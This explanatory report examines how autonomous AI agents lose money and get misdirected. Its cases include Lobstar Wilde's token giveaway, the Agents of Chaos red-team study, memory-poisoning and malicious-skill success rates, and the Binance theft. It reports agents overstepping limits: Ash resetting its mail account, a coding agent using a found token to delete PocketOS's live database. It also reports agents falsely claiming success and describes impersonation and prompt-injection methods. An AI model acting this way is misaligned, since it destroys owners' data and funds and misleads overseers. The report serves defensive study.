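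Researchers Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and their co-author Zhao works at Ava Labs, which develops the Avalanche blockchain. Their employers have little to gain from exaggerating holders' losses, so the totals seem fairly credible. The researchers attribute the losses to an immature market instead of a flaw in the basic model, which is the more favorable explanation for the industry. The data cover only one boom and collapse, so it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

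## Costly mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also lose money on a routine action without a thief or a malfunctioning wallet or exchange. It carries out the action correctly but is wrong about a fact, such as how many tokens it holds or whether an earlier order went through. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's record (everything the model receives about its task and past actions) from the world (the actual state of the balances, files and databases). These losses happen when the two disagree and the agent acts on the record.

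An agent can also have the facts and still judge badly. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a Stockholm café in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, but the eggs would probably have exploded in it.

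Some of Mona's other orders look more like the result of a faulty record of what it had already bought. According to AP (2026), it bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café. An Andon Labs employee thought this was probably because earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context window. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees.

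This kind of failure doesn't involve prompt injection either. In the best-known case, a stranger asked an agent for money, and the agent didn't treat the request as an instruction from its owner. The stranger's story may have persuaded the agent to give something, but it doesn't explain why the agent gave about a thousand times more than it intended.

### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

The agent, Lobstar Wilde, belonged to Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who described the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. For weeks he had kept his OpenClaw agent away from accounts and money. On 20 February 2026 he gave it an X account, access to trading services and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. ForkLog reports that he asked it to turn the money into $1 million. In his launch post, quoted by HODL FM, he says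 he told it to "make no mistakes", an instruction that gave the model nothing specific to check.

Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, sent 5 per cent of the supply to the agent's wallet and arranged for the wallet to receive fees from trading in the coin. After the agent read a book about squandering wealth, it made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR for people who begged for money on X, sending them the tokens and posting a mocking comment.

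On 22 February, Pash noticed that the agent's heartbeat had not run for more than six hours. The transcript contained a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The harness included that tool call in every request, so the provider rejected each one. Compaction failed too, because it also needs the model to answer a request. Pash gave up on the session and started a new one.

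The new session loaded the workspace files, so the agent kept its character, tools and saved notes, but it had no record of where its tokens had come from. Pash told it to catch up by reading the old conversations. They showed it buying tokens for beggars, and it started doing so again.

A user called treasure David then wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR without checking its balance first. When it checked afterwards, it found about 52.4 million tokens, assumed they had all come from the purchase, and sent them all to the user.

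| Moment | LOBSTAR in the wallet | What the agent's record contained |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | About 52 million, mostly a gift | The holding and its origin |
| After the reset | The same | The habit of small gifts, but not the existing holding |
| After the purchase | The same, plus about $300 worth | A balance of about 52 million, which the agent took for the purchase |
| After the transfer | None | What the agent took for an ordinary small gift |

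The balance was accurate and up to date, but the agent had no earlier balance to subtract from it. At the prices implied by press reports, $300 would have bought roughly 36,000 to 63,000 tokens, so the agent sent about 800 to 1,500 times too many. The blockchain's record of the purchase would have shown the right number.

Pash blames the loss on the 200-character limit. That did cause the crash, but a new session started for any other reason could have had the same gap. He also notes that OpenClaw's prompt to save notes before compaction never ran. It might not have helped, because by his own account the size of the holding hadn't seemed worth writing down. The information may still have been available to the agent, which had checked balances in the old session and could read that session's transcript. It used the transcript to work out how to behave but didn't retrieve its holdings.

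### A decimal error or a publicity stunt

Before Pash published his explanation, one X user suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number from an API and sent 52.439 million. A simple slip like this is unlikely, because the agent sent the wallet's entire balance, and a thousandfold error would have matched that balance only by coincidence.

The possibility that the agent misread the balance itself as 52,439 is harder to rule out. That would explain why it mistook such a large number for the amount bought with $300. But the agent would still have had to overlook its earlier holding, so this misreading would add to Pash's explanation, not replace it.

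The cause of the transfer is unclear from the agent's own statements. It posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", although the request was for 4 SOL and its usual gift was worth hundreds of dollars. CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* adds that the agent blamed its poor arithmetic. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the transfer to a misunderstood request, but Pash says the agent understood the request and was mistaken about its wallet.

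Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, reports that LOBSTAR's price rose 32 per cent within a day. Trading fees went to the agent's wallet, so Pash stood to gain from the attention. One X user pointed out that the recipient had sent his proceeds to a wallet that already contained $50,000, the same amount Pash had given the agent. This is weak evidence, because people often move money between their own wallets and $50,000 is a round number.

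Pash's explanation seems the most convincing because it accounts for why the agent sent everything and fits how OpenClaw stores sessions. But he had an interest in the token's success, and his post doesn't include the transcript of the transfer, which would be much better evidence than his summary.

### Why the loss has several sizes

Estimates of the loss range from $250,000 to $450,000, partly because sources value the tokens at different times. The recipient made about $40,000. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* values the tokens at $250,000 when the agent sent them and more than $420,000 later, after the incident had made them famous. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 at the time of the transfer and almost $550,000 at a later date. The agent posted that it had lost a quarter of a million dollars, which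 supports the lower figure for the time of the transfer.

All these figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, but a holder can't sell 5 per cent of a memecoin's supply at that price. In a common type of trading pool, the amount of SOL multiplied by the number of tokens stays constant. If the pool contains SOL worth S dollars, and someone sells tokens with a quoted value of V dollars, the seller receives, before fees,

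S × V / (S + V).

CryptoRank reports that the pool had about $300,000 of liquidity. If half of that was SOL, no sale could have raised more than $150,000, and tokens quoted at $250,000 would have brought in 150,000 × 250,000 / 400,000, or $93,750. The recipient sold within about 15 minutes and received less than half of that, so the pool may have been smaller at the time or other people may have sold first.

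Pash could hardly have sold the tokens for much more himself, and he hadn't paid for them. His cash loss was therefore probably closer to $40,000 than to $450,000. He reports that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, thanks to trading fees and the attention. An owner whose agent made the same mistake with USDC would have lost the full amount, since a dollar token keeps its price when someone sells a lot of it.

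### Which limits would have stopped the transfer

The table applies several safeguards to the case, using the valuation of about $442,000.

| Safeguard | What the agent could have sent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 million tokens, about $442,000 | The model alone sets the amount |
| Cap of 5% of holdings per transfer | 2.6 million tokens, about $22,000 | The cap rises with the balance |
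| Cap of $500 per transfer | Nothing, because code would reject the request | The code needs a reliable price |
| Gift limited to the increase in the balance after the purchase | About $300 worth | It covers only gifts bought for the occasion |
| Owner's approval | Nothing, if the owner noticed the amount | The owner may be asleep or may not read the request |

The percentage cap would have prevented most of the loss but still allowed a gift about 70 times too large. A percentage makes sense for trades, where an investor wants to limit how much of the portfolio depends on one decision, but the right size for a gift to a stranger doesn't depend on how many tokens are in the wallet. The cap is also weakest in this kind of failure, because the larger the holding the agent hasn't accounted for, the more it can send.

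A fixed dollar cap doesn't depend on the balance, but the code has to convert tokens into dollars, and a memecoin's price can double in a day. A cap in tokens avoids the conversion, but its dollar value changes. By the lower estimate, 50,000 LOBSTAR were worth about $240 at the time of the transfer, and about $550 at the price Godbole reported the next morning. Either kind of cap, like the trade cap in DX Terminal Pro, also needs a daily total to limit repeated payments.

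*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) includes a cap per payment, a cumulative limit and a list of permitted recipients among the rules that code can check. The cap and the cumulative limit would suit an agent that regularly gave money to strangers, but the recipient list wouldn't.

Comparing balances addresses the cause most directly. Pash recommends checking the balance before and after a transaction. If the wallet held 52.40 million tokens before the purchase and 52.45 million afterwards, the agent had bought 50,000. It would be safer for the harness to enforce this as a limit by recording the first balance, calculating the difference and refusing to send more than the difference.

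Many other checks would have let the transfer through. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes a wallet system that confirms the wallet has enough money before it signs anything, but Lobstar Wilde's wallet did have enough. Yin also proves that, under stated assumptions, each request either has no effect or has exactly the effect that the software displayed beforehand, and only once. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the displayed amount is what the owner wanted. A person might notice a wrong amount in the preview, but nobody sees the preview when an agent runs unattended. In Yin's example, an agent with permission to make transfers turns "send one unit" into a transfer of ten, and the system allows it. Yin considers limits on amounts, destinations and frequency the most valuable addition to the design.

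### When a report of success or failure is wrong

Yin's own system made a different mistake of this kind on 30 April 2026. An agent was supposed to swap 200 USDT, another dollar token, for bitcoin each day. The part of the system that carried out the swap wrongly reported a failure, so the agent reasonably tried again. Both swaps settled, three minutes apart, and the agent spent 400 USDT instead of 200.

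Yin changed the system so that an agent must confirm on the blockchain that the first attempt had no effect before it tries again. If the software can't tell what happened, it now reports uncertainty instead of failure. Under these rules, none of the 87 recorded runs of the daily purchase agents bought twice, but only 28 succeeded. In another 28, the agent referred the matter to the owner rather than sending a second transaction. For a small daily purchase, missing a day is usually better than buying twice, but an owner who needs to sell during a crash might reasonably prefer to risk selling twice.

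A false report of success can leave an owner unprotected. *Two Losses, Two Systemic Bugs*, a post by Liu written in the voice of an AI that trades small sums, describes a bet on the exchange OKX that the price of ether would fall. The trading program placed a stop order to close the position if ether rose to $1,983.41. The exchange reported that it had accepted the order, but the order never became active. The program eventually closed the position at $2,006.02. The account's history showed that all four stop orders placed so far had failed the same way.

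The post also describes a bitcoin position that reached twice its intended size on 25 February. A scheduled job and a manual test ran at the same time, and neither checked for an existing position. The loss was $6.63 instead of about $3.30. Code with fixed rules made these trades, so a conventional bot can fail in the same way as a language model. The program now allows only one run at a time, checks for open positions before each order and confirms that every stop order is active.

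Language models also produce false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the system's state contradicts. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, false success accounted for 75.8 per cent of failures among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the misaligned episodes. It also quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. Yin's purchasing agent similarly accepted the false report that its first swap had failed.

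Pakhomov and colleagues measured how false reports affect the rest of a task. They stopped agents in AppWorld just after a change to a database, then independently varied whether the change had taken effect and whether the agent's record showed success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there. The table shows the share of tasks they completed.

| Report in the record | Change took effect | Change did not take effect |
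|---|---|---|
| Success | 49% | 28% |
| Failure | 38% | 45% |

The models did better with a true report in both situations. False reports of success did more damage than false reports of failure, probably because an agent may retry a step it believes has failed but has no reason to return to one it believes has succeeded. The benchmark may understate the harm from false reports of failure, since repeating a payment can do far more damage than repeating other steps.

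A related experiment examined 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong value. The researchers either added a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, or rewrote the history as though the agent had saved the correct value. With the note, the next model got 66 per cent of the remaining items right, compared with 51 per cent with a note that contained no information. Rewriting the history lowered the share from 50 to 44 per cent. An owner who restarts an agent should therefore leave its mistakes in the log and add a plain statement of the current facts. Pash's agent was missing a fact rather than relying on a wrong one, but a line such as "your wallet already holds 52 million LOBSTAR, which were a gift" would probably have helped it too.

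Pash considers agents like his "actually fairly safe" when everything works properly, and thinks the main danger is unexpected breakdowns. That fits the crash, which came from a bug that a newer version of OpenClaw had apparently already fixed. But the software was working again by the time of the transfer. The new session loaded, the purchase settled, the balance was correct and the tokens arrived at the address the agent had chosen. Pash understood what a reset erases, and still didn't think to tell the agent what was in its wallet. Owners who know less about the software have even more reason to set a fixed cap in code before they give an agent any money.

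## Whose instructions an agent follows

The agent Lobstar Wilde sent tokens to a stranger who had asked for money, treating him as a beggar, not as its owner. Agents can also mistake a stranger for their owner, or a sentence in an email for an order. These mistakes are hard to prevent because the model receives everything as text in one prompt, including the owner's instructions, a colleague's message, a web page and the agent's own notes.

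The harness labels each piece of text with its source, and developers train models to give an owner's words more weight than a web page's. But the labels are part of the same prompt as the text, and the model still has to judge what counts as an order because nothing separates commands from other text. A well-written banking program keeps a customer's name separate from the command to pay, so it doesn't carry out a command typed into the name field.

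Ignoring everyone except the owner wouldn't work either. The agent that moved a meeting overnight was useful because it did what a colleague asked. Its owner had given colleagues a little authority over meeting times, but hadn't said whether they could also ask to see the rest of the week's appointments. Li and colleagues call such agents insecure by default because they combine inputs that are not equally trusted, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access in a single loop.

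### Five ways to misdirect an agent

| Method | What the outsider does | What the agent gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | Asks for something without posing as anyone else | Whether this person may have it |
| False identity | Poses as the owner or another trusted person | Who is asking |
| Prompt injection | Puts an instruction in an email, page or file that the agent reads for another purpose | Whether the text is an order at all |
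| Altered memory | Gets a false fact or rule into the notes that the agent uses later | Where its own notes came from |
| Malicious skill | Publishes a skill that does more than its description admits | What the skill will do |

These methods often overlap. An email with a hidden instruction may tell the agent to save a false note, so that a prompt injection also alters the agent's memory. For the owner, a false note can be a longer-lasting problem than an open request, which normally ends with the conversation. The note can affect every later session and may not do any damage until weeks after the message that planted it.

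Pairing and allowlists can keep strangers from making requests in a chat, but they don't stop instructions that arrive in an email or in a skill the owner has installed. A malicious skill can also contain a script that runs on the owner's computer without the model reading its code, so even a model with perfect judgement might not detect what the script does.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

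*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of people trying to misdirect working agents. In February 2026, the team set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, with email, Discord, lasting memory and unrestricted shell access. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

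The researchers gave untrusted people direct access to the agents' chat channels, which OpenClaw advises owners not to do. The agents could also rewrite their own instruction files. The results therefore apply better to an agent that many people can talk to, such as one on a company's Discord server, than to a private assistant that answers only its owner.

People also started most of the actions. The agents rarely scheduled work for themselves, even when their owners told them to act autonomously, and many scheduled jobs failed until an upgrade on 10 February. When one owner told an agent to check email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly, and fixing this took several days of rewording the instruction.

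The study describes eleven cases.

| Case | What happened | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash disabled its own mail program to protect an outsider's secret | Open request |
| 2 | Agents ran commands for people who didn't own them, and Ash handed over a list of 124 emails and the text of nine | Open request |
| 3 | Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number, then disclosed the whole email that contained it | Open request |
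| 4 | Ash and Flux replied to each other for about an hour | Open request |
| 5 | Ten emails with large attachments put the mail server out of action | Open request |
| 6 | Quinn's answers on politically sensitive topics broke off with an error from the model provider | None |
| 7 | Ash deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server after a researcher kept blaming it | Open request |
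| 8 | Ash wiped its own files for someone using its owner's name | False identity |
| 9 | Doug taught Mira how to download research papers | None |
| 10 | Ash removed people from Discord under rules that an outsider had edited | Altered memory and prompt injection |
| 11 | Ash emailed an invented accusation to its contacts | False identity |

Case 9 was a success, and in case 6 the interference came from the provider. In seven of the other nine cases, the researchers didn't pose as the owner, although some invented a deadline or a reason for the request. Better identification would not have helped much in those seven cases, because the agents complied without any evidence that the person asking had authority.

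In case 3, for example, the agent Jarvis withheld a Social Security number when somebody asked for it directly, but shared an email that contained it. The owner and the number were fictional. With a real mailbox, the same request would have exposed a bank account number and medical details as well.

### The secret in Ash's mailbox

In the first case, a researcher who didn't own Ash asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and it agreed. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher asked it to delete the email that contained the password.

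Ash had no tool for deleting email, because its owner, Chris, hadn't finished setting one up. It suggested some partial solutions, but the researcher kept pressing. Ash then looked for other ways and found that it could reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this, and she approved it again when Ash asked for confirmation.

Ash wiped the mail set-up on its own machine, lost access to its email and reported that it had reset the account. The secret email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server, where Chris saw it. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

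Ash asked twice for approval before a drastic action, but it asked the person who wanted the action rather than the owner, who would bear the consequences. A rule such as "confirm before doing anything irreversible" would not have prevented this unless it also specified who had to confirm. The harness could enforce that by accepting approval only from the owner's account.

### The owner's name in a new channel

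In case 8, Ash detected a false identity at first and was deceived by it only later. Ash had been refusing a researcher's requests for information about other people and referring him to Chris. The researcher changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was not Chris's and refused.

The impostor then opened a private channel with the agent under the same false name. The model had no record of the earlier refusals in this new session, and this time it relied on the name and the tone of the messages. It accepted a command to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, changed its name and gave him administrative access.

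Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. The ID would then be available in every session, but the model would still have to check it each time. Code could compare the sender's ID with the owner's before the model receives the message and refuse administrative commands from any other account. OpenClaw's own developers had made a similar mistake in the 13 allowlist bypasses, where the software trusted names that people could change.

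Pairing would normally have kept the private channel closed to a sender the owner had never approved, but a colleague with permission to chat could have tried the same trick.

### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

In case 10, a researcher proposed that he and Ash write a constitution for the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document stayed on an outside website, where the researcher could change it at any time.

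The researcher later added special days to the constitution, on which agents were supposed to behave in particular ways. When he reminded Ash to follow the constitution, it refused about half the time. He reworded the rules after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It tried to persuade other agents to shut down, sent emails that its owner had not authorised, and removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members. Ash also shared the link to the constitution with other agents without being asked.

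The model had some reason to trust the link because it was in Ash's own notes, but the linked text had changed since the model agreed to it. An agent would be safer if it saved a copy that its owner had read. Moltbook's skill has the same weakness by design because its instructions are fetched regularly, although in that case the owner has at least installed the skill.

### What the failed attempts show

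Some of the most recognisable attacks failed. In more than 14 variations of one attack, a researcher tried to get an agent to spread a malicious message by disguising instructions as encoded text, an image, a system setting or a mark of authority. The agent refused every time. The agent Ash also refused to forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher presented the task as a harmless technical challenge.

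Jarvis, which had given out private emails, refused to alter them on the server. In another case, agents refused to let an outsider browse their configuration files and told each other what they knew about the suspicious requests. Across the study, the agents were fairly good at refusing requests that looked like attacks, but much worse at refusing ordinary requests from people who had no right to make them.

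In one test, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, posing as their owner, Andy, and claimed that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the story, and then confirmed their decision by messaging the Discord account to ask whether it was still Andy's. The reply was yes, but an impostor would have given the same answer, so the check couldn't show that the email was false.

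These results can't show how often an agent would fail, and the researchers didn't set out to measure that. They chose the attempts as they went along, changed them after failures and didn't record every unsuccessful one. A study of this size would probably find a breach even if attempts rarely succeeded. If each of the twenty researchers had made ten independent attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent.

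The refusals don't establish safety either. If 14 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 19 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. One researcher's variations on one idea aren't independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

One successful attempt still shows that an agent can fail. This matters more for security than for ordinary reliability because an outsider can choose the weakest point and try again, as the researcher did with the constitution. If an agent refuses half of all attempts, an outsider who makes four independent attempts has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

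### How often altered memory works

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured success rates in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. They tested four models in OpenClaw, running on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. Twelve scenarios covered leaks of private data and actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a false refund or deleting files.

In most tests, the researchers first altered something the agent keeps between sessions: its memory file, the files that describe its identity and rules, or its skills. In a later session, they sent a request that could lead to a harmful action. They also tried each scenario without altering anything. They ran 88 test cases on each model and averaged the results over five runs. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action without stopping to ask. The table shows the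 percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
| Altered memory | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 | 74.4 |
| Altered identity or rules | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 | 64.3 |
| Malicious skill | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 68.3 |

Altering the agents' memory roughly tripled the average success rate of attacks. For example, a false note that the owner routinely approves a certain kind of refund makes the next one look normal. The agents accepted between 87.5 and 100 per cent of the false memories. They were somewhat more careful with their identity files, where Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 65.4 per cent of the changes.

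The percentages show what happens once hostile text or code has reached the agent, not how likely an ordinary owner is to be attacked. The researchers sent their prompts over Telegram, where OpenClaw would normally ask an unknown sender for a pairing code, and they installed the malicious skills themselves. How often hostile text or code reaches an agent depends on who can write to it, what it reads and which skills its owner installs.

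Wang and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes from the architecture and not from any particular model. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Every model became much less safe when its stored files were altered, but false memories worked twice as often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as on Claude Opus 4.6, so an owner's choice of model also mattered.

### Altered memory with a wallet attached

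In 2025, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a study of ElizaOS, showed that an outsider could plant a false record in an agent's memory that later caused it to send cryptocurrency to the wrong address. ElizaOS saves facts from its conversations, so a person who could talk to the agent could influence what it remembered.

That study covers models and software from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how easily the same attempt would succeed today. The larger change since then is in how some agents hold money. A false memory could still lead an agent in DX Terminal Pro, or one connected to Walt, to make a bad trade, but it couldn't make the agent send the funds to a stranger, because neither setup lets the agent withdraw them. An agent that uses ElizaOS's Ethereum plugin with a private key has no such protection, and a false address in its memory could cost the owner everything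 in the wallet.

### Skills written by strangers

*VeriGrey* (2026) notes that anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and that agents can add skills to themselves. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a report by the security company Trend Micro on malicious OpenClaw skills that distributed Atomic macOS Stealer, which steals data from Apple computers.

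Far fewer skills are malicious than insecure. The network equipment and security software company Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26 per cent of about 31,000 agent skills, or roughly 8,000. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, such as writing a password to a log, so this figure is not a count of malicious skills, though people sometimes repeat it as one. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that static analysis, which examines code without running it, may fail to distinguish malicious skills from careless ones and from legitimate security tools.

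ClawHub's scans and warnings should help an owner who reads them before installing a skill. They help less when an agent installs the skill unattended, unless code stops the installation.

A scan also can't show what a particular agent will do with a skill. The same instructions may be harmless in an agent that can only read a calendar but dangerous in one with a wallet. VeriGrey therefore tests the agent itself. If a skill fetches its instructions from a server, those instructions can also change after the scan.

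### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Some coverage presented the theft as a case of AI turned against its owner, because the attackers had used one of Binance's own AI tools.

According to Binance, the tool was one step in a campaign that lasted about five months. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that it began in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September, someone posing as a recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.

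*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used the internal AI tool and the second engineer's computer to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transactions. Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets themselves, which gives the tool a larger role than the sequence of events supports.

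Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, regards the use of the victim's own AI as the only new element of the Binance hack. He told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the other steps relied on familiar methods and that "none of it required a model". One of the causes he named was an overly broad deployment permission, a kind of weakness that conventional attackers have exploited for decades.

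There is no good evidence that Binance's AI tooling acted unattended in the theft. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried it out. Binance has referred only to "compromised internal AI tooling", which could mean an agent with shell access or a much simpler assistant. It has hired a security company to review the incident.

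The case most resembles one of false identity. The attackers controlled an employee's computer, so the tool may well have treated their requests as his. If so, people chose each step, but Binance hadn't authorised those people. A company that gives an agent an engineer's permissions has to assume that anyone who takes over the engineer's computer will also control the agent.

### Which defences helped

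Wang and colleagues also tested three defences on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates after its files were altered. The first added facts to the agent's memory, such as a note that refunds are irreversible. The second added safety rules to AGENTS.md. The third was a security skill with a checklist that the agent had to go through before acting. The table again shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

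| Defence | Nothing altered | Altered memory | Altered identity or rules | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Facts in memory | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Rules in AGENTS.md | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| Checklist before acting | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

The checklist did best in every column, probably because the model had to examine a specific action rather than recall a general warning. It worked only when the harness loaded it at the start of a session, because the agent didn't open the installed skill on its own.

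The three defences did little against malicious skills because all three are written instructions, which can't stop a script that the model never reads. A sandbox could keep such a script away from the owner's files, and a Stripe key without refund permission would block refunds whatever information the agent had about its owner's habits.

The results may also overstate how well the checklist works. Asking the owner for confirmation counts as a successful defence, so an agent that asked about everything would score perfectly but get nothing done while the owner slept. An owner would also need to know how often the checklist interrupts legitimate work.

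Wang and colleagues measured that drawback for a different defence, an instruction not to change the memory and identity files without the owner's approval. It cut the share of harmful changes that the agents accepted from 87 to 5 per cent. But it also cut the share of harmless changes they accepted, such as recording a contact's details, from 100 per cent to between 0.5 and 13.2 per cent, depending on the model. The models were refusing nearly all changes rather than distinguishing harmful ones from harmless ones.

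This is a serious drawback for an agent that is supposed to learn unattended, but less serious if the owner can read a short list of proposed notes once a day. Most harmless changes would then go through a few hours late. The owner would still have to recognise any false notes, and a plausible new email address is harder to spot than "refunds never need approval".

Add-on security products vary in what they cover. *ClawKeeper* (2026) compared its own defence with seven others on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, using the model GLM-5. One of the others, OpenClaw Shield, supported only one category and stopped 11 of the 20 attacks in it. An owner who installs a product like this may feel protected against attacks that it doesn't try to detect.

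Users have reached much the same view from experience. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and collected 543 suggested remedies. The study groups them into seven strategies and recommends using several together because no single fix covers every weakness. Its posts come from people who had something to report, so they are better evidence of what problems owners meet than of how common those problems are.

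### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models did not always resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded less often on Claude Opus 4.6 than on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every condition, but Opus 4.6 is also a larger model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out at about the same time as Opus 4.6, accepted nearly every false memory.

*Agents of Chaos* offers only a rough comparison of models. The worst failures involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, but the researchers also gave Ash far more attention than the other agents. The two agents on Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the email about Andy's stolen account, but they also ran commands for a stranger and, without telling their owner, stored her conversations in files that kept growing.

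All of these models now have successors, so the percentages probably overstate how easily an outsider could misdirect the best current ones. Better judgement should help most with open requests and false memories, where the model has a chance to notice that something is wrong. It helps less with a script that runs without the model, or with requests from a stolen computer that look exactly like the owner's.

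Repeated attempts also reduce the benefit of a better model. False memories led to harm in 44.2 per cent of the tests on Claude Opus 4.6, half the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each attempt were independent, an outsider who tried three times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A limit on what the agent can send or spend holds however many times the outsider tries.

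## Who is responsible for an action nobody approved

A limit in code can keep a loss small, but someone still has to deal with whatever gets past it. Responsibility involves three questions, which can each have a different answer: whom the agent's act binds, who bears the loss, and who is at fault. If a printer puts the wrong price in a shop's catalogue, the shop may have to honour that price and its insurer may cover the difference, although the printer made the mistake.

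The agent can't be any of these people. It owns nothing, so it can't pay for a loss, and the law doesn't recognise it as a person others could sue.

### Why the owner might answer for everything

The simplest answer is that the owner is responsible in all three senses. The owner chose to run the agent, gave it access to accounts and money, and could have restricted that access. Someone who creates a risk for their own benefit and could have reduced it should answer for the results.

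The commentator Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects the blame to fall on whoever wrote an agent's instructions, gave it its powers and held the records of what it did. With a personal agent, that may include people besides the owner.

An owner who chooses an agent doesn't choose everything it does. The model provider trained the model, and the owner can't inspect the result. In the tests on OpenClaw, false memories led to harm twice as often with one Claude model as with another, so the provider's work clearly affects the risk. The provider can reply that it sells the same model to everyone and has no practical way to judge whether a $300 gift is sensible for one customer. The owner can judge that much better.

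Owners also don't always know what their agents can access. Brinsa recounts that in late April 2026, a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. When a credential caused trouble, the agent turned to a token that it had come across in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave access to PocketOS's cloud hosting, and the agent erased the storage volume that held the live database. PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it, but that isn't the same as authorizing the agent to use it.

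An owner's ability to limit the agent depends partly on the developer. OpenClaw's developers chose permissive defaults for shell commands and sandboxing, and newcomers may not know they can change them. The developers can reply that they give the program away and document the risks. If volunteers had to pay for every owner's losses, few would publish software.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving fault. It exempts free software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a user couldn't rely on it to recover money lost in an agent's bad trade, even if the developer were a company.

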